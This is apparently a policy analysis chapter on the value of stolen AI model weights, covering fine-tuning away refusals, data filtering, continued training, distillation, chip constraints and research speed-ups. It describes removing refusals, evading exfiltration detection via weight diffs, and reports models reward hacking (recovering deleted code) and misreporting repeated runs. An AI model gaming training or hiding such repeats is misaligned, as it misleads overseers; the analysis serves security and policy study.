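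The best public test of how much capability a skilled attacker can add to a model comes from OpenAI, which tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training software, which a real attacker would also have to steal.

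Removing the refusals was easy. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests.

They then trained the model on biology questions and gave it practice with a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had collected training data specifically for that weakness.

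For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 security puzzles, each with a hidden answer that proves success. Its performance on professional-level puzzles improved only slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither the trained model nor o3 succeeded even once without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach, and training on more puzzles did not fix them.

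OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached the company's "High" level of risk in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company was judging whether to release its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was fairly small and their harness simple. But they had better training software and more experience than almost any thief. Since they couldn't improve the model's hacking by fine-tuning it, a criminal group probably couldn't have either.

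OpenAI's failure to add certain skills to gpt-oss is less reassuring about a stolen model, because fine-tuning is weakest at giving a model new abilities and the thief of a leading model has the least need for them. A thief who stole a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, would already have the skills that gpt-oss lacked, and would need to do little more than remove whatever refusals got in the way.

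### Knowledge the model never learned

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their filter searched the training text for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest version removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version used a small AI model to keep some harmless documents in the data for the final part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

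The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and as well as before on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this extra training as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data, which quickly undid the other defences, did not bring the knowledge back.

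Computing was only a small obstacle to the attack, which took about 17 hours on two H200s and would cost around $230 at the November price. Training the reference model on the same number of tokens would take about 127 chip-hours of arithmetic and cost less than $900, although the thief would have to rent enough chips to hold the model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more.

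They think good data would be harder to get. The specialist documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and those were relatively harmless stand-ins. Dangerous material would take rarer expertise to produce and would be hard to check, because a wrong answer about a laboratory procedure can look as convincing as a right one. OpenAI asked 12 biologists with doctorates to set the human standard for one of its tests. A thief without such people could pay for the training and still not know whether the model had learned anything useful. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would be much of an obstacle, and neither study measured how much a real attacker would need.

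O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use an answer contained in a scientific abstract they were given, so an agent that can search for papers could fill some of the gaps in its knowledge. Combining such documents with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried. The study used small models, and its questions tested recall, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack.

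Filtering also has to remove enough material to weaken the model's hazardous capabilities. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model without the same reduction. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. Removing material on a narrow branch of virology leaves most of a model's uses intact, but removing everything useful to a hacker would also remove much of what a programmer needs to secure software.

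Filtering training data could protect against theft in a way that refusals and outside filters can't, because the stolen model would lack the sensitive knowledge. Developers of closed models have a reason not to filter, since biologists who use that knowledge are paying customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive material in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users. A thief would then also have to steal the database or employ someone who knows which papers to give the model.

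## Continuing to train a stolen model

Fine-tuning can remove a stolen model's refusals or adapt it to a particular task, but OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous suggests that it adds few new skills. A thief who wants a more capable model has to continue training the stolen one, on a scale closer to the developer's own. Someone who can run a model may not be able to do this training. In 2025 DeepSeek, one of China's strongest AI companies, failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips, although other engineers were already running its existing models on them.

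### How it differs from fine-tuning

Continued training can mean further pretraining, in which the model again learns to predict the next token in a very large body of new text. It can also mean large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by practice. Developers often do both.

Further pretraining on a trillion tokens would use a million times as much data as the fine-tuning example in the previous section. For the reference model, it would take 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 417,000 H200 chip-hours at the same speed as in that example. This would cost about $2.9 million at the late-November rental price and take about a month on a cluster of 512 chips.

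Changing every weight also commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 32,000 GB for the reference model. That would fill 227 H200s before the software stored anything else.

A failed fine-tuning run wastes a day or two, but a large run can go wrong after weeks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its latest family of models, describes sudden jumps in the model's error during pretraining. Going back to an earlier saved copy stopped the jumps only temporarily. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert layers and found two techniques that prevented them, though it doesn't fully understand why the techniques work.

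Further pretraining can teach a model things that fine-tuning doesn't. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes training DeepSeek-V4 models to turn planning problems, such as scheduling deliveries, into programs that a solver can run. Fine-tuning alone raised the smaller model's score on one test of setting up such problems correctly from 34% to 49%. With further pretraining on the subject before the same fine-tuning, the score reached 59%.

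### Replacing the missing ingredients

The missing optimiser state is easy to replace. It consists of running averages, and with DeepSeek's settings for V4, each step keeps 90 or 95% of the old values, so the averages mainly reflect the last 10 to 20 steps. A thief can start with very small changes to the weights and have usable averages after a few dozen steps. Training on a trillion tokens at V4's batch size would take more than 10,000 steps.

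The training settings matter more. DeepSeek increased V4's step size over the first 2,000 training steps, held it steady for most of the run and cut it to a tenth near the end. A finished model comes from the end of such a schedule. If the thief keeps the small final step size, the model learns slowly, but a larger one can destroy some of what it learned earlier.

Thieves can borrow settings from published recipes and test them on smaller models. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, ran tests on a smaller model before training its model Composer 2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor, 2026) describes giving a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of further pretraining. The versions that predicted code better also did better after reinforcement learning.

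Small trials don't catch every problem. Cursor found that a fast, approximate method of division, used when rounding numbers to 4 bits, made reinforcement learning break down after roughly a hundred steps. The same method did no harm in an 8-bit format. Engineers usually learn such details when a training run fails. These details resemble the tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli describe, although Cursor has now published this one.

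The original training data is harder to replace. A model trained only on new material tends to lose older skills, because the same weights store both, so developers mix in material similar to the original data. A thief could use public text for this or have the stolen model generate it. But too much machine-written text can make a model's output less varied and lower in quality, which is why DeepSeek filters mass-produced pages out of its training data.

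A laboratory that trains its own models has less data to replace. DeepSeek collected more than 32 trillion tokens for V4 and would have little need for another developer's web pages. It would still lack the other developer's material that isn't on the web, such as solutions written by paid experts and records of agents at work.

The thief may also lack the checkpoint, or saved copy, from before post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Further pretraining on raw text can weaken these abilities, so a thief who has only the finished model may have to teach them again. The thief could have the model produce many examples of its normal behaviour before the new training starts, then fine-tune it on them afterwards. Cursor seems to have managed without the earlier checkpoint, since it started from Moonshot's openly released Kimi K2.5, which appears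 to have been through post-training already.

Reinforcement learning tasks are probably the hardest part of training to replace, because each one needs a problem, a place to work on it and a reliable way to judge the result. Cursor gave the model a separate virtual computer for each attempt and ran hundreds of thousands of them per cluster. It also ran a copy of its product's servers so that the model could practise with the tools it would use for customers.

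A capable model can help make new training tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes having an agent delete a feature from a working program, then training the model to rebuild it and using the program's existing tests to check the result. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. But the model learned to cheat. It once recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled a program to reconstruct what was missing. If a thief didn't notice such cheating, further training would reinforce it.

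Answers in many subjects are hard to check because there is no equivalent of a program's tests. For these tasks, DeepSeek had its V4 model grade answers against written criteria and trained it to grade better. A stolen model could also grade answers this way, although it would probably miss the errors it makes itself.

### What Cursor and DeepSeek spent

Composer 2 is the closest legal equivalent to continuing to train a stolen model, since Cursor built it by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, so Cursor used about three times as much computing on K2.5 as Moonshot had.

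On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's engineers, K2.5 scored 36% and Composer 2 scored 61%. That put Composer 2 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a little behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The gain was smaller on public tests. Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, where Moonshot had measured K2.5 at 50.8%. On a multilingual test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while K2.5 scored 73.0% in Moonshot's measurement and 65.1% in Cursor's harness.

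Cursor's training made K2.5 much better at Cursor's kind of work, but the public results don't suggest a general improvement on the same scale. One would expect this, because Cursor trained the model on tasks like those in CursorBench and in the same harness. A specialized improvement might still be enough for a thief who wants the model for one narrow purpose.

DeepSeek reported in *Nature* (2025) that it spent $294,000 turning its V3 base model into R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. That is about 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for V3's final training run, though it excludes earlier experiments on smaller models. Most of the money went on reinforcement learning, which used 512 Nvidia H800 chips to train the model on maths, coding and other problems with answers that software could check. The score of R1-Zero, an experimental version trained this way, rose from about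 16% to more than 70% on a high-school mathematics competition.

The table applies the same proportions to the reference model's final training run. The figure for Composer 2.5 comes from The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, which reports that Cursor's additional training used 85% of the computing.

| Project | Starting model | Additional training, relative to the starting model | Same proportion for the reference model | Time on 10,000 H200s |
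|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 base | 5% | $3 million | 2 days |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 3 times | $170 million | 3½ months |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Almost 6 times | $325 million | 6½ months |

These sums are probably too low. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, which uses the chips' arithmetic less efficiently than training does.

A thief is unlikely to improve a stolen model as cheaply as R1 was made. V3's base model had little training in reasoning, so a small amount of reinforcement learning brought out a lot of ability. The finished weights of a leading model in 2026 already include those gains. Further progress is more likely to cost what Cursor paid.

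Both companies also had advantages that a thief might lack. DeepSeek was training its own model, so it already had the base checkpoint, data, settings and software. Cursor had recent Nvidia chips, a research team of 54 people and detailed knowledge of how programmers use its product. It also had help from Fireworks AI, which generated the model's practice attempts. Moonshot described Cursor's use of K2.5 through Fireworks as part of an "authorized commercial partnership", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

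### Training on Huawei's chips

Chips that run a model well can still be poor at training it. When a service runs many separate copies of a model, a faulty chip stops only one copy. In a training run, all the chips must finish each step together and combine their results, thousands of times, so one faulty chip can stall the whole run. Training also involves calculating how to change every weight, which requires extra software for each part of the model.

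After DeepSeek released R1, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, describes persistent technical problems. Even with Huawei engineers at its office, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on inference. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable, had slower connections and came with inferior software.

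DeepSeek then seems to have obtained better Nvidia chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that the company was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025).

Technical evidence followed in November 2026. Different chips generate a model's random starting weights in slightly different patterns, which remain detectable after training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and found the pattern of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300. This shows that one of those chips generated the starting weights and makes it likely that the same kind of chip trained the model. The report estimates that training used 2,000 to 2,500 such chips for two to three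 months.

Meanwhile, researchers made progress using Huawei's chips for shorter training jobs. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reports that a team including Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, changing every weight.

*SLAI T-Rex* shows how much engineering this took. With the public training recipe, the chips reached only 12% of their theoretical arithmetic speed. Communication between chips took up about half of the working time the institute measured, and V4's unusual method for looking back over earlier text ran slowly on this hardware. The team raised the speed to 34% of the theoretical figure by dividing the work differently and rewriting the slowest software, partly with an AI agent. That is close to the 35% Unemployment Labs assumed for Nvidia's chips, although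 each Nvidia chip has a much higher theoretical speed.

That engineering could save a thief weeks of training. Assuming a 910C has a theoretical peak of 780 trillion operations per second, 1,000 of them would need about 76 days to train the reference model on a trillion tokens at the starting efficiency, and 26 days at the final one. The institute also had V4's published design and an existing recipe to improve on.

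Post-training is still a much smaller job than pretraining. V4-Pro's pretraining covered 33 trillion tokens, while the institute's fine-tuning used 10,000 examples after a round of further pretraining. But at least one Chinese company may already have trained a large model without Nvidia chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on other specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the published weights.

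DeepSeek now plans to try again. It aims to use Huawei's Ascend 950s as the main hardware for training its V5 model, possibly in 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned data centre with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors to expect Huawei's training chips from as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

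Huawei's software for these chips has also improved. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main tools. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. As of early November, though, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) still described the Ascend's main role at DeepSeek as inference. More than a year after the failed attempt, DeepSeek, one of China's best laboratories, had yet to show that it could pretrain a leading model on Huawei's chips. A less experienced thief with the same chips would probably do better to run the stolen model as it is.

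### Using the stolen model as a teacher

A laboratory with its own strong model can leave the stolen weights unchanged and train its own model to imitate the stolen one. Rivals can already buy a model's answers and train on them, but a thief with the weights gets much more information from the same text.

At each position in a text, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V4) and then picks one. Someone who buys access to the model usually sees only the token it picked. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a buyer would need dozens of answers to the same prompt to estimate those numbers, whereas anyone who has the weights can read them directly. The probabilities show which other tokens were plausible as well as which one the model picked.

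The thief can also have the student model write the text and use the stolen model to judge every token. Engineers call this on-policy distillation. For each token, the software calculates:

difference = sum over all possible tokens of student probability × log(student probability ÷ teacher probability)

Training reduces the difference between the two models, which is zero when they agree. The student gets corrections for its own mistakes. If it only copied the teacher's finished answers, it would get few examples of how to recover from those mistakes.

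Such detailed feedback is especially useful for agents. One bad tool call among hundreds hardly affects whether a task succeeds, so ordinary reinforcement learning does little to train the model to avoid it. To address this, Cursor added a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. A thief could use the stolen model to correct a weaker one in this way.

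DeepSeek already uses on-policy distillation. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in different fields, then used them as teachers to combine their abilities in a single model, instead of running a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. DeepSeek had the weights of every teacher, just as a thief would have the weights of the stolen model.

The cost is modest for a laboratory. Suppose the student has 49 billion active parameters, like V4-Pro, and learns from 100 billion tokens. The reference model uses 200 billion operations to judge each token, and training the student on it takes about 294 billion. Processing all the tokens would take about 34,000 H200 chip-hours, or $240,000 at the November price. Generating the student's text would cost extra.

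A thief who has the weights can also see the model's full reasoning, which many paid services hide or summarise, and no provider can notice the requests and close the account. Before training a student model on the stolen model's outputs, the thief can remove the stolen model's refusals so that the student doesn't learn them.

Comparing probabilities token by token works best when both models divide text into the same tokens. If they don't, the thief has to convert between two vocabularies, which loses some detail, or use only the written answers.

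Training on a model's written answers, without its weights, can transfer a lot of its ability. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help, and the resulting model scored 73% on the same mathematics competition. The Alibaba model scored only 47% when trained directly with reinforcement learning instead. Having the weights therefore adds to a method that already works well, but how much it adds is uncertain for today's largest models.

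### Which model to develop

A laboratory with its own model would probably run the stolen one straight away and train its next release on the stolen model's outputs. It would probably still put most of its long-term training into its own line of models, because it has their data, settings and earlier checkpoints, and its software already suits them. Continuing to train the stolen model makes more sense if that model is far ahead, because a weaker or smaller model trained on its outputs may not be able to learn everything it can do.

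Continued training also leaves the model's size and basic design largely fixed. After building two products on K2.5, Cursor began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

Secrecy matters too, particularly for a company that publishes its models. Unemployment Labs found that Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same random numbers as Kimi K3, so traces of a model's origin can survive later training. If a company published a model built from stolen weights, the original developer could probably recognise it. A distilled model would have its own starting numbers, although its style or its answers about its identity might still reveal which model it was trained to imitate. An intelligence agency that kept the model to itself would have less to fear from either kind of evidence.

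A thief who still had access to the developer's systems could also steal later improvements instead of trying to reproduce them. During reinforcement learning for Composer 2, Cursor regularly sent updated weights to its inference servers. Each update changed the trillion-parameter model so little that the differences compressed to a few gigabytes. At one gigabit per second, 5 GB takes 40 seconds to copy, compared with about four and a half hours for the reference model's full file. The difference between two released versions would be larger, because it combines many such updates, and the thief would need an exact copy of the earlier version to apply it to. But a developer that relies on noticing very large transfers could still miss a thief who copies only the differences.

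## Using a stolen model to speed up AI research

A laboratory that develops its own models can also use a stolen one to help with its research. The argument is that leading models already speed up their developers' research, and a thief can run a stolen model, so the thief's research should speed up by the same factor. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times faster, and expects that a country that stole it could get the same speedup.

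That only follows if the thief also has the other things the developer's research depends on, mainly experienced researchers and chips for experiments.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes such a theft in detail. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and its Chinese rival DeepCent. China has pooled much of its 12% share of the world's AI computing power in one national project, which is about six months behind OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress, which comes from better methods rather than more computing power. The scenario attributes about half of normal AI progress to better methods and half to more computing power, so tripling the first half roughly doubles the overall pace (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2).

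In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February. Its hackers use an insider's administrator credentials to get into 25 servers and copy a 100-gigabyte piece of the file from each, all in under two hours. The scenario describes the file as 2.5 terabytes holding 5 trillion half-precision parameters, but half-precision parameters take two bytes each, so the file should be 10 terabytes. The error hardly affects the theft, since each server could still send a piece four times as large in under 20 minutes. It matters more for running the stolen model, because one copy would need at least 71 H200 GPUs instead of 18.

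The stolen model is useful to China because it already has a project that can use it. Chinese spies have also been collecting OpenBrain's research secrets for years. Russia steals such secrets too, but gets little from them because it has no comparable project. Its attempt to steal Agent-2 fails.

Dean (2025) argues in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, that secrets are much easier to steal than weights. Dean assumes that a month's most important findings fit into 10 kilobytes of text and that about 1,000 employees could probably reproduce them from memory. Dean also says that stealing secrets requires moving a million times less data than stealing the weights, although the figures given, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion. A state that can steal the weights will therefore probably also have many of the methods. A thief with only the weights would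 gain less than China does in the scenario.

China's advantage from the theft doesn't last. By March, OpenBrain's next model has quadrupled the company's algorithmic progress, and by June OpenBrain is making about a year of such progress every month. When a reader suggested that China would steal again, one of the authors agreed that this was very plausible and said that leaving it out had been a toss-up. The author's main reasons were that OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make another theft much harder and slower to prepare, and that China had less to gain because it was by then only two or three months behind.

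The point about security is reasonable, but the point about the gap is weak given the scenario's own numbers. Once OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every month, a lag of two or three months amounts to two or three years of research at the old pace. China would then have more reason to steal a model than it had in February.

### Why faster researchers still wait for experiments

The scenario also says that stealing an earlier model, which made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, would speed up China's research by nearly 50%. Whether a speed-up carries over this well depends on the chips available for experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to write the code and then train models to test it. AI can help a lot with the ideas and the code, but the available chips limit how fast the models train.

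A simple formula gives the two inputs equal importance:

research progress = √(research labour × computing for experiments)

Here labour means people's work plus whatever AI adds to it. Tripling labour with the same chips makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (√3). Tripling the speed of progress would take nine times as much labour.

Under this formula, extra labour speeds up a laboratory with few chips by the same proportion as one with many, although the smaller laboratory starts from a slower pace. But the stolen model has to run on chips that the laboratory could have used for experiments. Suppose tripling its labour takes 1,000 H200s, enough for 62 copies of the reference model and nearly 1,200 agents. A laboratory with 10,000 H200s gives up a tenth of its experiments and works 1.64 times as fast as before. One with 2,000 gives up half and works 1.22 times as fast.

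The gain shrinks much further if labour is a poor substitute for computing. A harsher formula has this property:

research progress = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ labour + 1 ÷ computing)

If a developer with labour and computing both set at 1 triples its labour, its progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. A rival with the same labour but a tenth of the computing gains only about 6% from tripling its labour, because its researchers were already waiting for chips. The argument that a thief gets the same speed-up as the developer therefore depends heavily on which formula is more accurate.

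Nobody has good measurements of how much extra labour speeds up AI research. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that research progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45. Tripling labour with the same computing would then make research 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt also considers powers of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would make it 1.4 and 2.2 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

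The *AI 2027* team doubts that computing is such a tight limit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, they argue that smarter researchers use computing more efficiently, and that about half of AI's advance since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But the computing available for experiments also grew enormously in those years, so the record doesn't show that researchers could have found the same algorithms without that growth, as a laboratory short of chips would have to do.

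### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that models speed up their developers' research comes from METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic allowed to study its internal data. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

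The main measurement, an internal index that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

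Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. A thief who got that evidence along with the weights might learn something about how to use the model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's figure. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half when this extra computing is counted separately. This matters for theft because the extra chips don't come with the weights. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the model alone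 would make research 1.8 times as fast. If AI accounts for less than half, the figure is below 1.5. A thief without extra chips should expect, at best, a speedup close to what the model alone contributes.

Estimates of how much faster individual researchers work vary even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimated what the gain might be. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive (√8). Allowing for AI's wordier code lowers this to about two, and Kwa settled on roughly 2.5.

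Greenblatt guessed that the gain from Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was using in the spring, was only about 1.55-fold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain from newer internal models. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong. In an early-2025 METR experiment that Kwa cites, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

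People also disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work for a company's overall progress to double:

| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 times | Counts research progress only, using Greenblatt's formula |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 times | A third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which AI labour doesn't speed up |
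| The *AI 2027* team's model, according to Redwood Research | About 8 times | Similar method with different constants |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 times, perhaps 10 by now | Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner |
| Anthropic in April 2026, as Redwood Research reads it | About 40 times | Unpublished method |

Greenblatt strongly doubts Anthropic's figure and suspects that it reflects a loosely worded survey question. Even without it, the estimates differ almost threefold. Cotra, who also works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates that software progress must have become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. *AI 2027* assumed a similar speedup for Agent-2, the model that China steals in its scenario. Cotra's estimate would mean that Anthropic's researchers already get around ten times as much done, which is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of 2.5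 times in July unless the newer models are far more useful.

A thief would find it hard to get the same labour speed-up from the weights alone. Anthropic's researchers use their models with internal tools and on code they know well, and they have had time to learn which tasks to hand over. They also run the models on a scale few thieves could match. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times more computing power than members of the public do.

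### What models can do without researchers

METR studied skilled people working with models. A thief with few AI researchers would need the model to do much more of the work itself, and the evidence that models can do this is less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether a model can carry out a whole research project alone. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, and gave each 3,000 chip-hours for experiments and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch used a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

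Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. An experienced research team would probably catch this, though it would take some time, but a thief without such a team might spend months building on a method that doesn't work.

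Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed to match the paper's result even though their training data probably included the paper, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several experiments went badly.

This was one task, and the models had little computing power. A laboratory with 10,000 chips uses 3,000 chip-hours every 18 minutes, so a thief with that many chips could let the model try far more ideas. Still, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents can make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but in much of AI research it is not. In late 2026, then, a stolen model could speed up a good research team but not replace it.

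### Which thieves gain, and from which models

A laboratory that already trains strong models and is a little behind the leader gains the most from stealing one. It has researchers who can choose good problems and catch misleading results, and enough chips to test what the model suggests. China's best AI companies fit this description, but if their chip shortage slows research as much as the harsher formula implies, they would get much less from the model than its developer does.

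A company with plenty of chips but few AI researchers would gain less, mostly in engineering work that it can check by running the code. A small team of skilled researchers without chips could generate ideas faster than it could test them. A criminal group, or a state with no serious AI project, has no AI research for the model to speed up.

Even the best-placed thief would gain little research speed from stealing a model already on sale, because it and its competitors could often buy access. An unreleased model would give the thief help that only the developer had. The acceleration also seems to come from internal models. Mowshowitz points out that the data on Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that progress has not sped up apart from one jump, though someone could argue for that view from the public models alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's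 Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research with the models it had on 15 July.

The benefit lasts only until an equally good model goes on sale. Suppose a stolen model makes a laboratory's research 1.7 times as fast, but the engineers need two months to get it working properly. If the developer releases the model six months after the theft, the laboratory gets four months of faster work, which adds 2.8 months of progress (4 × 0.7). If the developer releases it after three months, the laboratory gains only about three weeks.

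A thief also has to decide when to steal a model, because a developer that discovers the theft will tighten its security, and Banerjee thinks there might be only one chance. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders can steal Agent-1, the model before Agent-2, while the company's defences are still fairly weak, or wait for a model that would speed up their research more and risk being unable to steal it.

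## What theft adds to open models, distillation and ordinary access

A thief who uses a stolen model for research loses the advantage once an equally good model goes on sale, and most other uses have a similar time limit. Many of the things a thief could do with stolen weights are also possible with an open-weight model, a model trained on a rival's answers, or an ordinary paid account. The added value of a theft is the difference:

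added value = sum over each month of (what the thief can do with the stolen model − what the thief could do anyway)

The best alternative to a stolen model depends on the thief and the task. A translation company can buy access to a leading model, so it would gain almost nothing by stealing one. A gang planning break-ins can't rely on a paid account, because the provider may refuse its requests or ban it, so the best open-weight model is a fairer comparison. The advantage of a stolen model shrinks as the alternatives improve, and once it reaches zero, the thief has a model that is expensive to run and does nothing the alternatives can't.

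### How far open-weight models trail

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly two to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on who measured the gap and how.

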